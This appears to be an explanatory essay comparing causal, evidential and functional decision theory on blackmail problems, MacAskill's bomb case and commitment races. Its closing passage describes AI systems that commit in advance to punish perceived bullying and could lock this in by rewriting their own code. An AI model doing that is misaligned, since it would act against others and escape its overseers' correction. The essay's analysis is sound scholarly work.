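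The label is more useful to an agent who can't do the full calculation each time, or who has to tell others in advance what she will do. A government that announces that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists needs officials to recognise the cases the rule covers, and potential terrorists to expect that they will. "We will do whatever turns out to be the best policy" wouldn't deter anyone who couldn't work out what that policy was. For this purpose, a slightly arbitrary baseline that everyone knows may be better than a more accurate one that people dispute.

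A simple rule will have gaps, though. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong describes a contract to build a car for £100 that doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs the builder £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer much prefers black. If the builder threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays more, a rule against giving in to threatened breaches of contract might not cover it. Richard Kennaway replied that both sides could reasonably presume the car would be black. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about what the parties expected instead of on the written terms.

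A rule also needs the parties to share some idea of the default. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers two superpowers in a contest that neither can leave or ignore. They have no clear default, so extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same. Even if both sides announced that they ignored threats, each could still describe its own demands as offers.

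## Why the ability to cooperate does not force an agent to pay

For an agent who compares policies, the argument for refusing to give in to a threat has three premises:

1. The threatener makes a threat only if he expects to gain by it.
2. Whether he expects to gain depends on the target's policy, because he can predict whether she will pay.
3. The target knows this, and chooses her policy with its effect on him in mind.

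If her policy is to pay, he predicts this and makes the threat, and she loses whatever he demands. She does better with a policy of refusing, because he predicts that she won't pay, expects to gain nothing from a threat, and doesn't make one.

An agent who responds to predicted favours will also respond to predicted threats, but she doesn't have to give in to them. An FDT agent decides to cooperate with her twin by comparing the possible outputs of her decision function. When she faces a threat, she makes the same comparison and refuses, because paying would cost her money and refusing would cost her nothing.

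Each premise can fail. Some people make threats out of spite, some can't predict what their targets will do, and some would threaten regardless of the target's policy. The target may also consider only what her act will cause from now on.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that would publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, he can't stop it. The agent can, but only by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. He would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. He predicts perfectly, and the agent has just received a letter saying that the program is running.

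Because the program will do the publishing, she can't hope he is bluffing. If she follows CDT or EDT, she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer knows she reasons this way, which is why he started the program. Before the letter came, she would have paid up to $1,000 for a way to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent asks what her function should return when its input is the letter. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he foresees that and never starts the program, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because a blackmailer who expected her to switch would have a reason to target her.

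A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never send the letter to someone who refuses, so it may seem odd to ask what she should do with it. A commenter in *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* calls the question a "category error" and says the meaningful question is what kind of agent she is. This objection has some force if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but it no longer applies if the blackmailer can make mistakes.

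### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose that the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay, and threatens agents who would refuse with probability r. A payer loses $1,000 every time. A refuser loses $1,000,000 with probability r. Refusing is the better policy when

r × $1,000,000 < $1,000, or in other words when r is below 0.1%

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is $100 less than paying, so the FDT agent refuses. With this error rate she could actually receive the letter, because the blackmailer sends it to 9 in every 10,000 refusers. If she does, she knows that he has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000, but she still refuses. Critics such as Schwarz think this is irrational, even though known refusers fare better on average.

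If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, because refusing costs $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

The threshold depends on how the demand compares with the damage. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, the target is an artificial agent that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has obtained its source code can release a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

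Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor, but the same calculation works for an imperfect one. Taking the damage as exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as r is below two thirds. This table shows the average cost of refusing in both problems:

| Chance that he threatens a refuser | Mechanical Blackmail (paying costs $1,000) | Counterfactual Blackmail (paying costs $100 million) |
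|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | $900 | $135,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $165,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| 60% | $600,000 | $90 million |
| 70% | $700,000 | $105 million |

The blackmailer may also overlook some people who would have paid. If he demands m, the damage is D, and he threatens payers with probability t, refusing is better when

r × D < t × m

Refusing is better than paying only if the blackmailer is more than D/m times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser, where D is the damage threatened and m is the payment demanded. This ratio is 1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail but only 1.5 in Counterfactual Blackmail. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail threatened only half of the payers, paying would cost $500 on average. An agent should then pay if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers, because refusing would cost $900 on average.

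The blackmailer also has a threshold for how sure he must be that the agent will pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, he gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so he should start the program only if he is more than 99.9% sure. The researcher with the virus needs to be only 60% sure, or somewhat more if he dislikes risk. A blackmailer who would suffer if his threat were carried out therefore has a good reason to predict carefully, so the second premise is more plausible when the first one holds.

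### When the blackmailer has an old copy of the code

An agent can refuse to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail even if it can't cooperate with a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that chooses between policies instead of acts. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, it picks the policy with the best causal consequences, which is to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing between policies can't put an agent at a disadvantage, because the agent can still choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation.

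This variant still pays in a problem called Retro Blackmail. Here the researcher has the agent's *original* source code, and the agent can modify itself after he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He uses the original code to predict whether the agent will modify itself to refuse.

A CDT agent reasons that its decision can't affect what the researcher finds in the old code. If that code shows that the agent would leave itself unmodified, he will release the virus even if the agent has committed to refusing. The agent will then lose $150 million with the commitment and $100 million without it, so it sees the commitment as a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of this prediction would spend up to $49 million to avoid the modification.

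An agent that counts every place where its reasoning runs, however, recognizes that the old code describes an agent that will face the same choice and reason about it in the same way. If this agent modifies itself, the researcher will predict this and won't release the virus.

This is the same reasoning that leads an agent to cooperate with its twin, except that the twin is now inside the researcher's prediction. So in Retro Blackmail, the ability to cooperate with a copy protects the agent. The difficulty of supposing that a function had a different output remains, because the agent has to work out what the researcher would have predicted if its reasoning had ended differently.

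### A letter that threatens nothing

EDT agents can cooperate with a twin too, but someone can take their money without even threatening them. In XOR Blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of the following is true:

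- the rumour is false, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and the agent won't pay on receiving the letter.

("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them. Paying is much better news, so she pays. But her payment does nothing about termites. It only affects when the letter arrives:

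| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent who would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **Agent who would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Among everyone the predictor might write to, those who would refuse do as well as those who would pay if their houses have termites, and $1,000 better if they don't. A defender of EDT could point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is only because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested.

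The losses can be large. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, called Evidential Blackmail, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of happening and would cost the agent $150 million. The blackmailer asks for $100 million. An agent who would refuse expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. An agent who would pay expects to lose the same $600,000 plus 0.996 × $100 million, for a total of $100.2 million.

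The usual defence of EDT in the smoking lesion problem doesn't work here. An agent who knows her own inclinations perfectly still pays, because she doesn't know whether she has termites, and once she has the letter, her act is evidence about that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her is to make her certain she won't pay, so that she can't even consider it. But having her choose a policy before any letter arrives would also stop her. At that point, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, and she can see that it would only cost her money.

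CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A CDT agent holds fixed everything her act doesn't cause, including the termites and the letter. She reasons that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still had termites, which means that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent reasons that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter, but she would still have had termites.

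It isn't clear that this is blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and won't do anything if the agent refuses, so the letter isn't a threat by the purpose test or the cost test. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky similarly objects that this isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail". The problem shows that an EDT agent will pay for good news, which is a different weakness from giving in to threats.

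*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) shows the same weakness in a case without an outside predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red or green. If the coin landed tails, the light is 90% likely to be red, and if it landed heads, the light is 90% likely to be green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

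John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he has already rigged it, so his confidence should be between 50% and 90%. According to EDT, he should therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed. According to CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that these probabilities depend on a disputed view about how people should update their beliefs when they may have lost their memory. XOR Blackmail avoids this problem but requires an extraordinary predictor.

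### Comparing the three theories

The theories give these answers when the predictors are reliable enough:

| | Dilemma with a twin | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Defects | Pays | Refuses |
| **EDT** | Cooperates | Pays | Pays |
| **FDT** | Cooperates | Refuses | Refuses |

FDT agents cooperate with their twins but refuse to pay in Mechanical Blackmail. This counterexample is enough to refute the inference, which the LessWrong editors reject, that an agent able to cooperate must pay. CDT agents pay even though they defect against their twins, so being unable to cooperate doesn't protect an agent from blackmail.

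The theories differ in what they let the agent's choice affect. Her twin's move and the blackmailer's prediction both depend on the output of an FDT agent's decision function, so she takes that dependence into account, which a CDT agent would not. Whether there are termites does not depend on that output, so she ignores the correlation that leads an EDT agent to pay.

Two separate features of an agent are involved here. One is whether she takes into account people whose choices match or predict hers without being caused by hers. This determines whether she cooperates with her twin. The other is whether she judges a policy as it looked before the threat arrived or an act as it looks afterwards. This determines whether she refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail. An agent can have either feature without the other:

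| | Judges acts after the threat | Judges policies before the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts only causal effects** | Defects against its twin and pays (CDT) | Defects against its twin and refuses (CDT with policies) |
| **Also counts matching choices** | Cooperates and pays (EDT) | Cooperates and refuses (FDT) |

An EDT agent who chose her policy in advance would also belong in the bottom right, because a policy of refusing is strong evidence that nobody will threaten her. So you don't need to accept all of FDT to believe that an agent can cooperate without paying. However, the features interact in Retro Blackmail, where an agent that counts only causal effects pays even if it judges policies.

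### When an FDT agent pays

These cases show that cooperating doesn't by itself open an agent to blackmail, but not that such an agent never pays. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents avoid giving others an incentive to extort them, but by their own calculation this depends on how well the extorter predicts the agent and how much he demands.

If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, the accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume in Newcomb's problem, a payer loses 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and a refuser loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. At that accuracy, an FDT agent would therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and would also pay the blackmailer. One-boxing is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the agent gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. Refusing a blackmailer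 risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so he has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. If he can't distinguish payers from refusers at all, refusing doesn't make blackmail less likely, so she pays whenever the demand is smaller than the damage.

A blackmailer can also succeed by asking for less. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent who turns down a demand for $1,000 will pay $800. If the demand were $100, the agent would refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate were below 0.01%.

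These calculations treat the error rate as fixed, just as Gauthier treated the proportion of cooperators as fixed in the argument Mintoff criticised. But a blackmailer who makes many mistakes may lose money and stop. The one with 99% accuracy gains an average of $990 from each potential target who would pay and loses an average of $10,000 on each one who would refuse, so he makes a profit only if about 91% of his potential targets would pay. More generally, suppose a threat would hurt the blackmailer as much as the target. If his error rate is high enough to justify paying, he can profit only if more than half of his potential targets would pay.

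The targets might therefore do better by refusing together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem in which ten agents can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know that they all follow CDT do not vote unless they already expect the others to. FDT agents vote, because each realises that the others reason the same way she does. If the blackmailer's targets are related in the same way, each can suppose that the others will refuse when she does. The blackmailer would then collect nothing and lose $1,000,000 for every mistake, so he would have good reason to stop once he realised that nobody would pay.

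In that case, the targets' ability to cooperate with each other would help them resist him. It would help less against a blackmailer who lost nothing by publishing, since he could threaten everyone and still profit if only a few paid.

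## Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made

A blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes threaten an FDT agent whose policy is to refuse to pay. Schwarz, who accepts CDT, argues that the agent should then pay, because her policy has already failed to prevent the threat.

### A dollar to avoid ruin

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay him $1 once. He predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, so he might threaten you even if you follow FDT. You are certain you will never face a similar choice again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone.

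Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because a blackmailer probably wouldn't have threatened someone who refuses. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since you can no longer avoid the threat.

In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's post objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. This is true, so the example needs a very accurate predictor. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and FDT would then recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar.

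He doesn't claim that this refutes FDT. He thinks refusing is insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and he says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz restated another commenter's example, which involves no threat. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she gave him $20 because she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her, and that otherwise she would have given him only $10. Fred has the $20, and nothing bad will happen if he says no. But under FDT the choice is between ending up with $11 and ending up with $10, so FDT recommends giving her the $9. This has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem, but nobody's life is at stake, and paying seems much less attractive.

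### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. You have to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but if you take it, a bomb inside will burn you slowly to death.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She was to put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted you would take the right-hand one, and she left a note saying she had predicted you would. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

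Under FDT, you should take the left-hand box. If your decision function returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb in that box. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs you $100, while a policy of taking the left-hand box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you. Taking the left-hand box is therefore the better policy unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

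MacAskill says this violates the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you know what situation you are in and what each option will give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. MacAskill says a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty, in reply to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe.

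The example also works with a less accurate predictor. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, FDT tells you to go left as long as the predictor mistakenly leaves a bomb for fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would go left. However, as one commenter pointed out, if you really saw a bomb there, you would have good reason to think you had been misinformed about the predictor. If such misinformation was likely enough before you saw the bomb, FDT would also tell you to pay the $100.

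### Which results count

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by pointing to its results. Abram Demski, who also defends this family of theories, makes the argument more precise in his comments on MacAskill's essay. He says we should judge a policy by its expected payoff before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

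MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says you should still choose avocado if your choice is judged by your earlier beliefs. Demski replies that you should compare policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was better than "choose avocado whatever happens" even by your earlier beliefs. His standard differs from ordinary learning only in certain problems, such as those where your policy affects what you observe.

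This answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with the gambler is imperfect. She can't take back the stake she lost, whereas someone who sees the bomb can still go right, and someone facing a blackmailer can still pay. If the agent is certain that the threat is real, Demski's argument can explain why she adopted a policy of refusing, but it doesn't show that refusing does her any good now.

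Schwarz says that among agents facing the same blackmail decision, those who pay do far better than FDT agents, who refuse. But he says that agents known to follow FDT may do better if we also count how often agents face blackmail, because fewer people threaten them.

Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

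Even an engineer who wanted to build the agent with the best life might have reason to avoid FDT. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents terrible options and CDT agents excellent ones. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best in every problem. They note that an agent who always chooses the alphabetically first option would do well if a predictor rewarded people for following that rule. They claim only that FDT seems to do best in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. In a fair problem, a predictor may reward people for taking one box, but not for the theory that led them to take it.

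Yudkowsky and Soares haven't managed to define fairness precisely. Suppose that in some game, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on how a player acts, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. They consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, but they can't say in general how to convert it into an equivalent game for a different agent.

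Schwarz also doubts that any definition would be neutral. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. Demski's solution represents each problem as a tree of one player's moves and chance events, which leaves no way to reward or punish her for her theory. This gives "doing best" an exact meaning, but only for people who already accept that we should judge policies from the start of the tree.

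Schwarz uses his *Procreation* example to test how much FDT agents gain, even by their own standard. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist, so FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent reasons that she already exists, so she doesn't have a child and is much happier.

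One commenter replied that this comparison is unfair because the agents face different problems. A CDT agent who doesn't have a child gets a good life, while an FDT agent who doesn't have one would never have been born. Defenders of FDT can also change the example so that each father followed the same theory as his child, in which case CDT agents would tend not to be born. The blog post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues for keeping the original version, in which people who follow CDT have better lives.

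The objection about fairness has some merit, but Procreation shows that following FDT differs from choosing the most useful disposition. Your disposition didn't cause your father to have you, so someone choosing it today would want you not to have the child. FDT recommends having the child because it evaluates each answer by what would be different if FDT gave that answer, including your father's choice.

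### Whether the agent might be inside the prediction

The LessWrong commenter dxu gave Schwarz a different reply. The example doesn't say whether the person facing the blackmailer is the real you or a hypothetical version that the blackmailer is considering. dxu says that if you refuse, you are very likely the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

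The argument is more plausible if the predictor runs a detailed simulation that can't tell it is a simulation. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay asked what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, then anyone who sees one knows that she is real and that the predictor has made a mistake. She should take the right-hand box, and updateless decision theory gives the same answer. If the simulation does see a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether she is real. If she is selfish, she should still go right, because going left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will soon stop existing whichever box she takes. Only someone who cares about the real person has a reason to go left in case she is the simulation.

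Even then, you would need to be very confident that you are the simulation before refusing is rational under CDT. Suppose the blackmailer wants $1 and ruin is again as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose also that you care about the real person as much as yourself, and that she would pay if he threatened her. If you are the simulation, refusing saves her $1. If you are real, refusing costs you $999,999 more than paying. Under CDT, you should therefore refuse only if you are more than 99.9999% sure that you are the simulation.

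The predictor may also have used only notes on scratch paper, in which case the agent has no reason to wonder whether she exists only in the prediction. This argument gives no reason to refuse to an agent who is certain that she and the threat are both real, but under FDT she should still refuse.

### Binding oneself in advance

Before being threatened, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act predictably as if you had.

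Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. Under CDT, an agent who can modify herself should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any that have already begun. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory rational if following it means abandoning it as soon as one can.

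But the CDT agent no longer wants to bind herself once the letter arrives. If she had bound herself to refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, and the blackmailer had threatened her by mistake, she would now pay up to $999,000 to be released from the commitment. If she hadn't bound herself, she can still pay the blackmailer. She may wish she had given up that option earlier, but that isn't a reason to refuse now.

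The same issue came up in the discussion of MacAskill's essay. One commenter noted that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left-hand box before opening her eyes. Another replied that, since she didn't make that commitment, she could say that taking the right-hand box is rational for her. He wasn't sure how to answer her.

### Which act to choose and which agent to be

MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. A chess game is won by checkmate, but players also follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can be an account of what makes an act right, or of which way of making decisions would benefit someone who used it. CDT and EDT are theories of the first kind. MacAskill says FDT is "not playing the same game" because he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which way of making decisions is best.

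He suggests applying CDT to everything, including acts, rules and character. Under this *global* CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, at least if other people can tell what she is like. Similarly, he says, you should become someone who refuses blackmail, although paying would be the right act if a blackmailer threatened you. The drawback is that, under global CDT, it can be right to become someone who will act wrongly, which is close to Parfit's view that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts.

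Yudkowsky and Soares find this split strange. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one you wanted to hide from her. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, since you would hope she followed another theory if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

Demski rejects the separation. He thinks the best way of making decisions should follow the best policies, and the best policies should select the best acts. So defenders of FDT can accept MacAskill's distinction and still think both questions should have the same answer.

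The debate continued in the summer of 2026. In June, a critic again argued that decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI, and a commenter accused him of winning by definition. A July proposal would rename the subject "commitment theory". It says you should resolve now to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, but it does not claim that burning to death is rational. For people who have made this resolution, it recommends the same acts as FDT. But it seems to give someone who never made it no reason to refuse, and the person in Schwarz's example may be in that position. The proposal also accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the resolution with a bomb in front of her.

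### Pride and concern for others

Schwarz thinks we can also get agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins by keeping CDT and changing what the agents want. If a blackmailer's target is so proud that she would rather see them both ruined than submit, refusing is the better option for her. It is still better when she is certain that the threat is real, so her policy and her act don't conflict. If the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, the harm to her pride from submitting has to be worse for her than losing $999,000.

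For the twins, the change is to make each care about the other. With payoffs of $10, $1, $15 and $0, suppose a player values each dollar her partner gets at w times one of her own:

- if her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 10 + 10w and defecting is worth 15,
- if her partner defects, cooperating is worth 15w and defecting is worth 1 + w.

Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above 0.5, so a CDT agent who cares this much about her twin will cooperate without considering whether their choices match.

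Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. He recommends work by Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn on how evolution could have favoured such motives. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises.

One of the 2022 commenters objected that changing an agent's goals to make up for a bad decision theory blurs the line between goals and strategies and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. The objection is fair if the question is what someone who cares only about money should do. It is less relevant to an engineer, who can choose the agent's goals as well as its theory.

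The engineer would have more practical problems. An agent who cares about everyone will also cooperate with a stranger who always defects, and get nothing, whereas an FDT agent would defect and get $1. A proud agent will refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of how his victims will respond, but an FDT agent would pay him. The engineer also needs some way to tell blackmail from hard bargaining, so that the right proposals trigger the agent's pride.

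CDT also faces problems that have nothing to do with selfishness, such as one Schwarz discusses in a 2022 comment. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, using the same data, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has affected one of them. It seems they should vote to fly on, and EDT agrees. But a pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something is wrong and the plane should divert. CDT therefore seems to tell all three to vote to divert. The pilots already want the same thing, so making them care more about each other wouldn't help. Schwarz found the case perplexing and said it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up.

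Yudkowsky and Soares discuss another case, based on an old story. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin, and letting it decide where you go would give you a 50% chance of escaping. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to you. A CDT agent turns the coin down because she evaluates each city as if Death's location didn't depend on her choice, and by that calculation she already has at least a 50% chance of surviving in one of them. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares argue for FDT using new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

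An agent therefore doesn't need a new decision theory to refuse blackmail or cooperate with its twin if it can have suitable preferences or, in many cases, bind itself early enough. The pilot and coin examples give a stronger reason to look for an alternative to CDT. But an EDT agent would vote to fly on and would buy the coin, so neither example favours FDT over EDT.

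## What happens when the threatener commits regardless of the reply

The argument for refusing assumes that the threatener considers the target's policy before he decides whether to threaten her. But he can also adopt a policy of threatening her whatever she would do and carrying out the threat if she refuses. Her policy of refusing then no longer prevents the threat, and she loses more by refusing than by giving in.

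### A game with two equilibria

Suppose that a threatener demands 10 from a target. If she refuses, carrying out the threat costs him 4 and costs her 50. With his payoff first, the results are:

| | The target would pay | The target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **He threatens** | 10, −10 | −4, −50 |
| **He doesn't threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two pairs of policies are equilibria:

- **He threatens and she would pay.** Without the threat he would get 0 instead of 10. If she refused, she would lose 50 instead of 10.
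- **He doesn't threaten and she would refuse.** If he threatened her, he would lose 4. She gets 0 with either policy, because no threat comes.

The case for refusing describes the second equilibrium correctly, but the first is also stable. (Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that games between programs have the same trouble, with many more equilibria.)

Anyone who allows him to bind himself to punish her should also allow her to bind herself to refuse. If a commitment is credible only when keeping it is in the agent's interest, neither her refusal nor his threat is credible. Once he has threatened her, she loses 40 more by refusing than by paying. Once she has refused, he loses 4 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it.

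The outcome then depends on who settles on a policy first. If she settles on refusing and he knows it, he would lose 4 by threatening her and nothing by leaving her alone, so he doesn't threaten. If he settles on threatening and she knows it, she would lose 10 by paying and 50 by refusing, so she pays. Each of them does 10 better by settling first than by settling second. If he settles on threatening and she settles on refusing, neither knowing the other's policy, he loses 4 and she loses 50, the worst result for both. This is close to the game of *Chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

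The threatener's resolve is a gamble on how targets will react to it. Among targets who would refuse an ordinary threatener, let y be the share who would pay one who has bound himself. An ordinary threatener gets nothing from any of these targets. A bound one gets

10y − 4(1 − y) = 14y − 4

on average, so he gains by binding himself if y is above 2/7, or about 29%. In Mechanical Blackmail, y would have to be above 99.9%. The problem is therefore most serious when a threat is cheap to carry out.

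### Why it is unclear who goes first

A clock can show which of two people who meet committed first, but it can't show this for agents who only reason about each other. A threatener might live centuries after his target and still commit first, if the target had worked out what he would do and adapted to it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) says that "first" refers to each agent's own sequence of learning and choosing, so the agent that goes first is the one that settles its policy before learning about the other's. Researchers call this order *logical time*.

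The order of the decisions is clear if only one agent simulates the other. If each tries to simulate the other in full, neither simulation ever finishes, so at least one agent has to stop and guess. Each may then believe that the other is adapting to it, but Armstrong's model of blackmail showed that they can't both be right.

A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argued that neither agent goes first, because each is only discovering what it was always going to decide, however long the calculation takes. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each agent will do, but neither agent knows it while deciding. Each agent may think the other is simulating it, even roughly, and would then have a reason to be stubborn, because its stubbornness would show up in the simulation.

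### Commitment races

Kokotajlo describes what happens when everyone wants to go first. His argument is about "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about, for example whether a threat created them. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives other agents have set up.

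Concern for reputation usually restrains consequentialists, who won't hand over their lunch money if they expect that to attract more bullies. But when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, an agent that commits early can largely control one that commits later. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, and so before it has thought very hard. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

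Commitments made in ignorance can clash. In one example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* gives, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

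Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they disagree. Each unit is worth the same to both, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, two thirds of the most each could have gained. If each insists on the solution that favours it, they demand 116.7 units between them. Each thinks the other is bullying it, and they fight, although neither meant to exploit the other.

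Kokotajlo argues that cleverness may not prevent this, because agents may commit before they are clever enough to foresee the danger and choose a better commitment. They would all benefit from waiting and learning more, but each benefits individually from committing a little earlier. He also thinks the rarity of such fights among people isn't very reassuring, because an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

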